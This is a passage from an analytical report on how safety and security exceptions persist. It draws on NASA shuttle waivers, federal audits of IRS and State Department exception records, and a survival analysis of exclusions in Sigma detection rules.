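Vaughan's claim that NASA followed its rules is too strong in the case of the launch constraint. Mulloy may well have had the authority to waive it, but Marshall had a duty to report it to higher management and did not. Vaughan's claim that the waivers themselves were not a way to evade a rule is better supported.

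Vaughan also accuses the Rogers Commission of misrepresenting engineers' warnings. She says it quoted a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the design unacceptable, when Ray had written that "no change" to the design was unacceptable. But the commission quoted that phrase correctly in its chapter on the history of the joint, and the two versions mean nearly the same thing anyway. Vaughan also argues that when Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned of a "catastrophe" in July 1985, he was using a routine label from NASA's failure categories that had lost its emotional force through constant use. Managers may have read it that way, but Boisjoly also wrote in the memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not routine wording.

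Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues on the task force that the company should stop shipping motors until it had a fix. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." His answer is consistent with structural secrecy, but less so with a culture in which everyone had come to see the damage as normal. The theory seems to describe the managers and reviewers better than the engineers closest to the rings.

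Cost could explain much of the same history. A redesign would have been expensive and slow, and people may have called the damage acceptable because calling it unacceptable would have required one. But Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, testified that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a design change at once. That suggests the information mattered, though the accident may have given him a more favorable view of what he would have done.

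Hindsight affects the whole inquiry. The commission examined risk charts only for the boosters and took the phrase "acceptable risk" in them as a sign of recklessness. Vaughan found the same phrase in charts for other shuttle components, and more than 700 parts were in the same criticality class as the boosters. This is a good argument against the commission's reading, but it also creates a problem for her theory. If engineers accepted anomalies all over the shuttle, most of them must have done no harm. Nobody has counted how many accepted anomalies stayed small, were eventually fixed, or kept growing. Without those numbers, a security officer can learn from the O-ring history how normalization works, but not how worried to be about any particular exception. Laboratory experiments on near misses come closer to isolating the effect of a lucky escape on the next decision.

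### The waivers on the books when Columbia was lost

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The inquiry describes an old exception register in unusual detail.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 5,396 hazards on NASA's Critical Items List. Of these, 4,222 were in the most critical classes, where a component failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the component. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

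Most items in the most critical classes therefore had waivers. Many of these waivers may have been sensible, since some parts, such as a wing, cannot have a backup. But a waiver that was justified in 1990 may not have been justified in 2003, after a decade of wear, repairs and new technology, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in that time.

Earlier reviews had warned NASA about its waivers. In 1988, a committee reviewing the agency's risk management called the waiver decisions subjective and found that the written justifications tended to defend a design as safe, sometimes ignoring significant evidence to the contrary. In 1999, another review team found deficiencies in the system for tracking waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that only the most expert users could operate the waiver section of NASA's problem database.

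*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that the newspaper Florida Today had found 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems at Columbia's last launch, twice as many as when Challenger was lost in 1986 but about half the board's figure. The article doesn't explain the gap between the two counts, but it mentions that a single type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers, so any total depends heavily on what the person counting treats as one waiver. The comparison with 1986 is more useful than either total, provided the newspaper counted both years in the same way.

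### From nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500

After the accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every known departure from the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements. By June 2005 it had cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. According to Kelly, thousands had covered parts no longer in use, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures for missions the shuttle no longer flew. Some were duplicates.

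The obsolete share of the roughly 5,500 deleted waivers was clearly large, but it can't be calculated exactly because the article doesn't give the number in each group. Even an organization that documents everything can evidently accumulate exceptions whose reasons no longer apply. NASA had also purged waivers after Challenger, and most of those on the books in 2003 had been there since then. These bursts of removal after each disaster fit the neglect explanation.

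The article opens by saying that the shuttles would fly with "90 percent fewer known problems." This is misleading, because a 90% drop in the number of waivers does not mean that risk fell by 90%. Deleting the waiver for a part that no longer flies does not make the shuttle safer. NASA also could not yet say how many of the remaining 500 waivers involved the most critical systems. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's deputy manager, said that managers could now concentrate on the real problems, which is a plausible and worthwhile benefit, though an indirect one.

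The clean-up also covered the waivers that were easiest to remove, those for parts in storage that nobody needed permission to fly. Its quick results therefore don't show that the same effort would clear exceptions people still use.

A security team might benefit more from a similar clean-up, because an obsolete login exemption usually still works and removing it from the system closes a security gap. Deleting only its register entry would make matters worse, because the gap would remain and nobody would be tracking it.

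### Foam and the limits of a waiver count

A well-kept waiver list would probably not have saved Columbia. NASA handled foam mainly through anomaly and hazard reports, and it repeatedly had to decide whether a foam strike counted as an anomaly at all.

Foam had come off the shuttle's external tank since the early flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that one area, the left bipod ramp, lost foam on 10% of the flights with visible evidence. Over 22 years, managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance issue, with the damage to be repaired after landing. On a flight a few months before Columbia's last, foam from the bipod area hit a booster. At the review for the following mission, managers restated earlier assessments and approved the launch. The head of Columbia's mission management team later looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy."

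Only foam strikes that managers declared to be in-flight anomalies went into the problem database, so it understated how often foam came off. A register of security exceptions has the same serious limitation, because it contains only the departures from policy that somebody recognized. If staff come to regard a weak setting as normal, they may never ask for an exception, and the register will list fewer exceptions even as security gets worse.

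The foam history resembles the O-ring history closely enough to support Vaughan's theory. In both cases, NASA used safe landings as the argument for the next launch. But the foam history isn't an independent test, because the people who found the pattern already knew the theory. The investigators had good reasons to hire Vaughan, who knew the subject best. She recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote chapter 8, which compares the two accidents.

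### Taking waivers away from program managers

Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint on the boosters and waived it, while also being responsible for having them ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same arrangement on a larger scale 17 years later, with the shuttle program in charge of schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. The program also paid for its own safety oversight, so the safety staff depended on the people they were checking. One official at Johnson Space Center held safety posts for both the center and the program and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

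The board contrasted this with SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy started two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE sets the requirements that keep a submarine from flooding and help it recover if it does. A program manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from the organization that owns the technical requirements and from a separate organization that verifies compliance. Neither organization is accountable to the manager for the submarine's budget or delivery date. The board found that the Navy granted few waivers.

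The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority funded directly from headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, including whether foam loss was one.

The logic is sound given program managers' incentives, but the evidence is weaker. The board selected SUBSAFE because it had a good record, and the program differs from the shuttle's in other ways that could explain why it grants so few waivers. For example, SUBSAFE's requirements are achievable, while many shuttle components could not meet NASA's fail-safe rule. Even a stricter official would have had to waive that rule or ground the fleet. An organization that copies the Navy's approval structure but keeps rules nobody can follow should expect a longer queue of requests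 rather than fewer exceptions.

Another of the board's comparisons has a similar weakness. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches, and the board credited the checks with greatly reducing engineering errors. The checks may have done so, but Air Force and commercial launches can also differ in rockets, budgets and experience.

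Distance from the program doesn't guarantee skepticism either. Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, worked at headquarters, several levels above the booster team. He later told the Rogers Commission that people in the program had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. An outside approver who gets all their information from the requester may be no more skeptical than the requester. This is probably why the board wanted the new authority to do its own hazard and trend analysis as well as sign waivers.

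### From O-rings to attackers

Security writers have borrowed Vaughan's phrase but do not always use it in her sense. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) recommends the term to the profession. Schneier describes workplaces where staff drop security practices as soon as they become inconvenient, and where managers ignore this. He takes his list of causes, which includes rules that workers consider stupid and a fear of speaking up, from health care, and says he repeatedly sees them in IT, especially in large organizations. He also notes that repeated false alarms can make a team complacent. The essay offers an experienced practitioner's judgment, without data or a proposed test.

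In Vaughan's account, people didn't know better and thought they were following procedure. The essay describes normalization as "flagrant violations of procedure become normal" even though everyone involved knows better, and one reader rightly objected in the comments that this is nearly the opposite of her point. Training and discipline might help with staff who ignore a rule they know, but they would do little for a committee that reviews an exception every year, finds that nothing has gone wrong, and renews it in good faith. Approved exceptions are much closer to the committee's situation.

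Even then, the comparison with the shuttle is imperfect, because cold weather doesn't target weak O-rings, while an attacker chooses when and where to strike and may go looking for the one machine that still accepts a password alone. If conditions stay the same, each safe flight is at least weak evidence that the next will be safe. Two years without a break-in might mean that the finance team's tool is hard to break into, or only that no attacker has noticed it yet. Once one does, the chance of a break-in can go from near zero to near certain in an afternoon, without warning.

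Attackers also hide, so a security team may lack the kind of physical evidence NASA had. NASA recovered its boosters from the sea after almost every flight, took them apart and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch. Its engineers had the evidence and misjudged it. A security team may see no sign of damage, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password can look just like the employee who owns it. When the exception comes up for renewal, the team may report in good faith that there have been no incidents, while the intruder is still inside.

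## What auditors found in government exception records

People who renew an old exception depend on the records made when it was granted. US government auditors can check those records more thoroughly than most outsiders because they can demand an agency's files, question its officials and compare the answers with what is running on the network. They often choose the systems or buildings that worry them most, so a percentage from one of their samples may be well above the agency-wide figure.

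### A one-year limit without reasons

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has a rule about as strict as Kean University's for granting exceptions, which it calls risk-based decisions. Officials may approve one only if meeting the requirement is technically or operationally impossible, or not cost-effective. In 2014, IRS policy said that these decisions "shall not be permanent" and made them expire after one year. Before an exception expired, someone had to renew it or address the weakness.

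The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined this process between December 2013 and July 2014. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based Decisions* (2014) describes the exception register as a spreadsheet of about ten columns. The spreadsheet listed the missing control and the date of the decision, but not cost estimates or detailed technical reasons. It also left out systems still in development and those the IRS did not class as major. For some exceptions, staff had filled in a good template with the alternatives they had considered, but the spreadsheet didn't link to those templates. Staff explained other exceptions only in a table inside a security plan that could be several hundred pages long.

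The cybersecurity office could supply few documents, so the auditors asked the officials responsible for recent moderate- and high-risk exceptions for their reasons. Only one gave a cost estimate or technical justification. On one platform, the official had accepted 27 missing controls, including secure communications, detection of unauthorized software changes, and a way to tell users apart. The agency's cybersecurity executives said they knew about every accepted risk in the systems already in use, but they did not know why officials had accepted those risks or what fixing them might cost.

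A one-year limit can't do much when the reason for an exception is missing from the record. The official who has to decide whether that reason still holds can investigate from scratch or simply sign again, which is much quicker.

TIGTA did not publish the number of exceptions more than a year old, although the spreadsheet contained the dates, so the audit doesn't show how often exceptions stayed in place past the limit. It is good evidence that the IRS could not review its exceptions properly. TIGTA recommended quarterly reviews, and the IRS agreed to one every six months.

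### Weaknesses with no exception on file

Later auditors often found that no record existed. TIGTA's *Annual Assessment of the IRS's Information Technology Program for Fiscal Year 2022* (2023) reports that the IRS had neither an exception nor a plan of action and milestones for 20 of 29 vulnerabilities.

The largest gap concerned old software. The IRS had promised to document the risk of running software near or past the end of its approved life, and it marked that promise as kept in September 2021. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024) reports that an IRS list from March 2024 showed 939 such software versions running on the network. When auditors asked for the exceptions, the IRS could produce them for three of the 939 versions.

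Some of the other 936 may not have needed an exception yet. The list included software with up to two years left before its cutoff date, and the IRS asked the people responsible for a product to decide about the risk only in the last 180 days before that date. Even so, three is very few for a process that was supposed to have been working for more than two years.

The IRS also gave the auditors 28 approvals for software no longer running on its network. It had produced only five documents for the three versions in use, so about 85% of the approvals it found were obsolete. Like many of the waivers NASA deleted after the Columbia accident, the obsolete ones were harmless in themselves, but the IRS had almost no exceptions on file for the software it still ran.

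The same audit examined 20 higher-risk corrective actions from the 270 that the IRS's technology staff had closed over four years, and found that the IRS had fully carried out 19 of them. Sixteen of those had worked, and two were impossible to test because the systems were changing. The other was the old-software promise, which didn't solve the problem because hardly anyone used the tracking process the IRS had built. The IRS had closed the one remaining action in 2020 after updating its written procedures, without evidence that it was fixing the flaws on time. When the auditors checked scans from 2023, 14 of 23 high-risk items were still open after the 60-day limit.

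### Closing a finding by accepting the risk

TIGTA's *The IRS Made Some Progress Implementing Effective Protection for the Platform* (2025) follows up on an earlier audit of a computing platform that the public version doesn't name. In 2021, the IRS agreed to clear the platform's backlog of overdue vulnerabilities immediately, and four months later it reported that it had done so. Scans from late 2024 still showed overdue vulnerabilities, although fewer than in 2021. This time, the IRS had a plan of action or a signed risk acceptance for each one.

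It had neither for the platform's overdue configuration weaknesses, which come from unsafe settings rather than flawed software. The IRS allows 120 days to fix a medium-risk configuration weakness and 180 days for a low-risk one. Its main manual required a record when staff missed the deadline, but another procedure let business units skip formal plans for medium and low risks. Staff who kept no record were therefore following that procedure but violating the manual. The IRS said it did not have enough qualified people and had to deal with the most serious weaknesses first. More than 2,000 of its technology employees had left since January 2025. Better reminders would have done little about that shortage, so the case fits the cost explanation better than simple neglect.

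Some of the platform's servers also had no protection against malicious code, because their operating systems were incompatible with the agency's chosen product. Managers said the lack of an exception for these servers was an oversight. TIGTA recommended that they approve either a risk acceptance or a plan to fix the problem. The IRS chose risk acceptance and gave the completion date as 15 September 2025, the day TIGTA issued the report.

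The approval did not make the servers any safer, but it made an official responsible for the risk and gave the next reviewer a record of it. But when auditors look for missing records, an agency can easily satisfy them by writing the record without fixing the weakness. Auditors sometimes suggest this themselves. Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management* reports that TIGTA recommended that the IRS formally accept the risk of keeping accounts on one system after 365 days without use. Closing the accounts would have removed the risk, though there may have been a good reason to keep them.

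An increase in exceptions after an audit may therefore mean that the agency is taking more risks, or just that it is recording risks it was already taking. To tell which, auditors would need to compare the register with the machines before and after the audit. The public can't do this for the IRS platform because TIGTA removed nearly all the counts before publication.

Auditors found that the IRS had missed the deadlines for fixing more than 2,000 critical network vulnerabilities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Data Security Risks Persisted in 2024, Agency Watchdog Finds*. In the most recent annual audit, six of seven sampled systems still had critical vulnerabilities that the IRS had not fixed within the required 30 days (O'Bannon, 2026, *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*). The sample is small, and a system fails this test whether it has one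 late fix or hundreds. TIGTA also credited the IRS with improvements in some areas (Bracken, 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says*).

GAO found a similar mixture at the IRS. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags New IRS Security Gaps 21 Fixes Still Outstanding* reports that the agency missed its own deadlines for fixing certain flaws that attackers were already exploiting elsewhere, but had resolved 14 of 30 older GAO recommendations. A late fix is an exception only if someone approved the delay, so counting only approved exceptions would make the agency look safer than it is.

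### What happened to 4,370 plans

Systems usually keep running while their plans of action are open, so an overdue plan is the closest thing in federal records to an expired exception.

The IRS created 12,089 of these plans between January 2005 and August 2022, according to TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023). At the end of that period, 2,555 were still open and more than 500 were late. The late plans included 23 for critical or high-severity weaknesses, four of which the IRS had first identified in 2017.

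TIGTA also published a breakdown of 4,370 plans created since the start of 2018. It is more useful than a list of open plans because it includes plans that ended. The "fixed" row below counts every plan the IRS had marked as completed, whether or not it had also checked the work.

| Status in August 2022 | Plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,973 | 68% |
| In progress | 778 | 18% |
| Late | 453 | 10% |
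| Risk accepted | 166 | 4% |

By these figures, most promised fixes happened, and officials rarely gave up on one and accepted the risk instead. Late plans were 10% of all plans but 37% of those still open, a real example of the snapshot bias described earlier.

The 68% figure probably makes the IRS look somewhat better than it should, though. TIGTA left out cancelled plans, and the IRS can cancel a plan for a weakness that still exists if it no longer counts as an unacceptable risk. Under IRS guidance this should be rare, but the audit gives no number. Many of the plans in progress were also too new to be late. The table doesn't include each plan's age, so readers can't draw a survival curve from it. The IRS could probably draw one from its own tracking system, since the auditors could check how long the IRS took to create plans and review closures.

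The figure also doesn't apply directly to exceptions, because officials promise to fix something in a plan of action, whereas in an IRS exception they claim that a fix is impossible or too expensive. The share they eventually fix should be lower for exceptions, perhaps much lower.

The auditors looked more closely at 401 plans, which they chose by judgment rather than at random. The IRS had failed to review 291 of them (73%) on time, and 295 (74%) lacked a required status update, a comment on the due date, or a good enough justification for changing that date. The team overseeing the plans had shrunk from 16 full-time employees in 2016 to eight in 2022, when each was responsible for about 225 active plans. The employees told the auditors they could do only basic oversight.

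This looks a lot like neglect, and differences between IRS offices give that explanation some support. In the research and statistics office, which had no procedure of its own for fixing weaknesses, 140 of 160 active plans (88%) were late, compared with 30% in a group of shared systems that had a new procedure and additional staff. The research office submitted evidence to close 25 plans after the auditors first interviewed its managers. This is what we would expect if neglect caused the delays, because submitting overdue paperwork doesn't require a new budget.

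But the offices with procedures also tended to have more people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of procedures from the effect of staffing. The criminal investigation division had introduced a procedure in 2022 and was still late on 57% of its plans. The Taxpayer Advocate Service was late on six of its ten plans. Its main obstacle was that the technology department had restricted work on many systems to essential repairs and updates, which a more attentive owner at the Service could not have changed.

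The audit also found that the IRS had not replaced estimated costs with actual costs for any of the 3,139 plans it had finished with, although staff were supposed to do so at the end of each plan. The estimates totaled $134.5 million, or about $43,000 per plan. None of the eight offices that the auditors interviewed knew about the requirement. As a result, officials deciding whether to accept a risk because a fix cost too much could compare the fix's estimated cost only with other estimates.

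A list of overdue plans can also be short because nobody looked for problems. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, outside auditors tested 24 major systems at 11 sites and in the department's cloud during 2025. The VA inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that some known weaknesses never entered a plan of action. The department's independent assessors could cover only a small portion of the systems up for authorization that year, and people who supported a system often assessed it themselves. If the department hired more assessors, its number of open plans would probably rise at first, even though its systems would be no weaker.

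The auditors closed six of their 23 earlier recommendations and added two, so 17 of the 19 in the new report carried over in some form. The department rejected all 19, saying that it had already started or finished many of the recommended actions and that others did not reflect the current state of its program. The auditors accepted the department's argument for concentrating independent assessments on the riskiest systems, but said they had seen no evidence that the assessors were doing so.

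### A decade of embassy exceptions

The State Department has kept exceptions to its building security rules since at least 1987. It grants "waivers" of two requirements in a 1999 law: a new diplomatic building must stand at least 100 feet from its perimeter wall, and US staff in a city must work on one site. It grants "exceptions" to its other standards, such as walls that can stop a vehicle. When a building can't meet a requirement, the local post proposes substitute protections and asks Washington for approval.

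The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Overseas Security Policy Board Exceptions* (2013) compared the records at 27 posts with those at headquarters and found that about a third did not match. In 15 cases, the post's security officer could not find a decision that headquarters had on file, while several posts had active exceptions that headquarters could not find. In August 2011, headquarters had more than 1,000 exceptions and waivers on file, some for buildings that the government no longer leased or that no longer existed.

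The age of these files is only limited evidence that temporary exceptions became permanent. The department grants an exception when meeting the standard is not feasible, and it requires a permanent plan to reduce the risk, so most of the 1,000 were probably standing exceptions from the start. An approval from 1987 might still be sound if the embassy is on the same narrow street and can't add 100 feet of land. The inspectors did not say how many of the files were obsolete, so the list doesn't show how often temporary exceptions became permanent.

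The register was also incomplete. For GAO's *Diplomatic Security* (2014), auditors inspected 43 offices and warehouses at ten posts, chosen for their relatively high danger and generally old, leased or temporary buildings. None met every standard. Of the 21 that needed an exception, 18 did not have one, including all nine warehouses that needed one. The inspectors in 2013 had also found people working in warehouses. Warehouses have weaker security requirements than offices, so classifying a building as one can let a post avoid seeking an exception to the office standards.

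Records were still a problem ten years later. State Department OIG's *Review of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Physical Security Waivers and Exceptions* (2024) found no approved exceptions for any of the building weaknesses covered by at least 14 recommendations from seven earlier inspections. Staff in Washington said requesting an exception was optional for a post if the department planned to fix the building in a future project, but the written rules gave posts no such choice. This practice keeps supposedly temporary weaknesses out of the register, where someone might notice if the project never happened.

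### Faster approvals

The department did get much faster at answering requests. The 2024 review measured the time from a post's request to its approval:

| Year of request | Approved requests | Average workdays | Within current targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14 | 416 | 1 |
| 2019 | 14 | 346 | 2 |
| 2020 | 12 | 370 | 1 |
| 2021 | 17 | 246 | 2 |
| 2022 | 9 | 141 | 3 |
| 2023 | 20 | 66 | 15 |

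The targets, set in 2022, are 82 workdays for a waiver and 43 for an exception. The inspectors said new procedures, standard templates and closer tracking contributed to the improvement.

The last figure may be too low because the inspectors, working in early 2024, counted only requests that the department had approved. This left out any 2023 requests that were still pending, while there had been five years to process requests from 2018. But the average had already fallen to 246 workdays for requests made in 2021, and there had been enough time to process nearly all of those, so much of the improvement is probably real.

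GAO had found that in eight of 32 approved packages of waivers and exceptions, people moved into the building before requesting permission. At one post, they had used a temporary building for more than a year and a half before they got a waiver. A wait of 416 workdays is about 20 months, and few ambassadors will leave an office empty that long, so faster decisions may do more than warnings to get people to request permission before moving in. The 2024 review did not check whether fewer people were moving in early.

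### Did posts keep their promises?

Approval usually depends on compensating controls, and the early evidence suggests that posts mostly complied. In 2013, inspectors found that only a few posts had broken the conditions of their exceptions, mostly in minor ways, although they had expected trouble. GAO found unmet conditions in three of the 32 packages it reviewed. One post had received permission in July 2010 on condition that it make several improvements. When GAO visited, parts of its perimeter wall were still too low or too weak to stop a vehicle, and some windows lacked film to hold the glass together in a blast.

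These results are better than you would expect from the paperwork, possibly because the security officer responsible for the windows works behind them, while an official who approves a weak login for a tax system has less personal reason to care about it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the IRS audits did not test whether officials had put their compensating controls in place.

Headquarters had no reliable way of knowing whether posts had made the improvements they promised. GAO recommended in 2014 that the department set up a process to check, but a decade later the inspector general found that it still had no formal process. Staff in Washington relied on the post's security officer to tell them when improvements were finished, or on a colleague happening to visit, though some did their own yearly checks. The office had once reviewed every post's improvements annually, but it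 last did so before the pandemic, under different managers. This fits Rasmussen's account of safety efforts that work only while someone keeps them going. The department agreed to introduce formal checks, with an estimated completion date of 1 January 2025.

### When the danger changed

An exception without an end date can still be safe if someone reviews it when circumstances change. GAO found that the State Department had no process for such reviews. One building received exceptions when its post had a low threat rating for political violence. The rating later rose to high, but nobody reconsidered the exceptions.

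In another city, two agencies were using hotel rooms as offices when a third got permission to join them. Each new group made the hotel a more attractive target, but officials did not revisit the earlier approvals. The approvals combined as they did in the finance tool example. At a third post, a consulate with permission to use one floor of an office building expanded onto a second. A security officer noticed only years later that the waiver covered just one floor. This case is closer to practical drift.

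GAO's clearest examples of temporary exceptions becoming permanent were temporary buildings. When the department opens one, it accepts weaker protection, expecting to close or replace the building within a certain time. Officials told GAO that a number of these buildings were still in use years later and that the decision to accept weaker protection had not been reviewed. At some posts, staff had worked for years in converted containers and other trailer-like structures that did not meet the standards for offices. GAO did not publish the number of these buildings, how long people had used them, or how many other temporary buildings had closed on time.

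GAO also cited an independent panel's finding that the State Department had labeled some missions temporary, or otherwise reclassified them, so that they did not have to meet physical security standards. These included the mission in Benghazi, Libya, where attackers killed four US officials in September 2012. The finding does not show whether a building that met the standards would have saved the officials.

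## How long exceptions last in detection rules, firewalls and code

TIGTA's breakdown of 4,370 IRS plans left out their ages, but researchers can work out how long an exception lasted if it was a line in a file that programmers kept in a version-control system. These systems save each change with its date, its author and often a short reason, so researchers can look up when someone added the line and, if it is gone, when someone removed it. The history includes exceptions that have ended as well as those still open, which avoids the snapshot bias that affects audits.

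Network engineers can keep the same kind of history. *The Evolution of Network Configuration* (Kim, Benson and colleagues, 2011) covers five years of router, switch and firewall settings at Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin. At Georgia Tech, a program collected the settings every three hours and saved a new version whenever they had changed. The configurations at both universities kept growing, but the networks were expanding too, so the growth doesn't show that old settings stayed too long.

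Two years earlier, Plonka and Tack, in *An Analysis of Network Configuration Artifacts*, used the histories of a campus network and a service provider's network to study how long individual changes lasted. They excluded retired devices because their files did not record when each was taken out of service. A study of exceptions that did the same would overstate how long they last, because scrapping a machine also ends its exceptions.

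### Estimating survival when most exceptions are still open

Estimating how long exceptions last takes some care, even with a complete history, because many haven't ended yet. Suppose a company has granted ten exceptions and wants to estimate what share of exceptions last a year. It removed two after three months. Four others are still in force but only six months old. The remaining four were granted more than a year ago, and the company removed one of those after ten months.

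Calculating a one-year survival rate of 70% from three removals out of ten wrongly counts the four recent exceptions as having already lasted a year. Leaving those four out gives three survivors out of six, or 50%, but discards the information that all four lasted past the third month. Averaging the lifetimes of the three removed exceptions gives about five months, which is an even worse estimate because most of the ten are still in force.

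The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each exception for as long as anyone has observed it. At three months, eight of the ten exceptions, or 80%, are still in force. At ten months, only four are still in force and old enough to count. The company removes one of them, so 75% of the four remain. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives a one-year survival rate of 60%. Repeating the calculation at every removal produces the survival curve.

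The method assumes that recent exceptions will end at about the same rate as older ones did. If the company started reviewing its exceptions more strictly last spring, the curve will overestimate how long the new ones will last.

### Nine years of detection rules

Security teams run software that searches records of logins, programs and file changes, and raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule. Most alerts are false alarms or harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a measurement from one security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks. Analysts who are tired of a particular false alarm can add an exclusion, a kind of exception that stops the rule from alerting in that circumstance.

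In December 2022, for example, a maintainer added an exclusion to a rule that alerts when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, kept triggering the rule because they removed and restored their own tasks. He explained this in a comment. The exclusion was sensible, but the rule contains nothing about when to review it.

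That rule belongs to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules with contributors from many organizations. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, published in August 2026, used Sigma's version history from December 2016 to April 2026. It covered 8,234 revisions to 2,355 rules whose detection logic had changed at least once.

Maintainers don't label their changes as exclusions, so a program had to find them by comparing each version of a rule with the one before. It recorded an added exclusion only if the rule had gained exclusions without gaining new conditions for raising an alert. When a rule gains both, a maintainer may have extended it to a new type of event and added the exclusion to keep the number of new alerts manageable, so the rule as a whole detects more than before. The program also counted the entries inside lists, since maintainers often add an exclusion by adding a name to an existing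 list. They made 503 of the additions (31%) this way, and comparing only the structure of the rules would have missed them all.

To check the program, the study's first author, Sudaroli Dhananjeyan, judged 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. He confirmed 48 of the 58 detected exclusions he could decide on, a precision of 0.828. Estimated recall, the share of real additions the program found, was 0.911. But he was the only human rater, he couldn't decide 27 of the 120 cases, and he discussed 15 with an AI model.

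The recall estimate is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest. The program found no change to the exclusions in 5,861 revisions, and the check of that group rests on only 13 decided cases. None contained a missed exclusion, but a single miss would have cut the estimated recall to about 0.70. A miss is fairly unlikely in this group, though, because the program found that the exclusions stayed exactly the same.

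### What happened to the exclusions

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every removal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 had a net increase and 37 had a net decrease. The number of rules grew, but net additions per rule also rose, from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

Most of those additions could in principle have been too recent for anyone to have withdrawn them, so the survival curve is better evidence. The study could measure a duration for 1,584 exclusions. Maintainers had removed 203 of them, and the other 1,381 were still in force in April 2026. The Kaplan–Meier estimates are:

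| Time since addition | Share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

The typical exclusion was followed for about three and a half years, so a lack of old exclusions doesn't explain why the curve flattens. About 52% of removals came within six months and 76% within a year. By these estimates, about 10% of exclusions disappeared in their first year, but only about 4% of those that lasted a year disappeared in the next two.

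The program's mistakes don't affect the result much. Its precision was 0.828, so about 17% of the edits it identified as exclusions were something else. Even if all of those had stayed in place for three years, about 84% of the genuine exclusions would have too.

The timing of removals is less certain because the program counted the exclusions in each rule instead of tracking them individually. It recorded an exclusion as removed once the count was no higher than it had been just before that exclusion was added. Suppose a rule gained one exclusion in 2018 and another in 2023, and a few months later the maintainer deleted the one from 2018. The count would fall back to one, so the program would record the removal of an exclusion a few months old, when the maintainer had actually removed one that had lasted five years. Some removals that appear early may therefore have been late.

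This test can miss removals, although *The Exclusion Ratchet* argues that it can only overstate how often maintainers remove exclusions. If a maintainer adds three exclusions at once to a rule that had one, and later deletes the original, the number falls from four to three and the survival data show no removal. The test can also count removals that never happened. The study traced one rule with 27 exclusions in detail, and all three that seemed to have been removed had only been respelled. The main result probably holds despite these errors, because even if each of the 304 withdrawals had ended a different exclusion, more than 80% of the 1,642 would still be in force.

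### The alert that never comes

*The Exclusion Ratchet* suggests, without having measured it, that exclusions last because they prevent the alerts that would lead someone to review them. People usually review a detection rule because it has raised an alert. An analyst investigates the alert, decides whether it was useful, and may then change the rule. A rule with an exclusion still raises alerts about other activity, so it seems to be working well.

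The explanation fits the early removals, because the person who added an exclusion still remembers it in the first few months and may notice a mistake, but later nothing draws anyone's attention to it. It also fits the earlier finding that exclusions lasted about as long where no other rule covered the attack technique, because maintainers can't learn which exclusion is the most dangerous from alerts they never receive. On those rules, 63 of 71 exclusions (89%) were still in place at the end, compared with 86% on the others. If anything, this small difference is the opposite of what careful management would produce, which is fewer remaining exclusions on the rules with no backup.

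Maintainers may find the bad exclusions within months, leaving mostly good ones that nobody has a reason to remove, which would produce a similar curve. Removing an exclusion also takes more knowledge than adding one, which would make old exclusions last even if they were easy to see. The survival curve doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

An experiment could test whether exclusions last mainly because they produce no alerts. A security team could pick half of its exclusions at random and record the events they cover without raising alerts. Each month, it would send the maintainers a count and a few examples. If missing alerts are the main reason that exclusions last, the maintainers should remove noticeably more from that half than from the other. If the exclusions are mostly sound, the examples will keep showing the same harmless upgrade, and the maintainers will rightly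 leave the exclusions in place.

### From a public collection to a company

Sigma exclusions have no end date, so the study shows what happens when exceptions continue by default. It doesn't measure how often a company would let a 90-day exception run past its end date.

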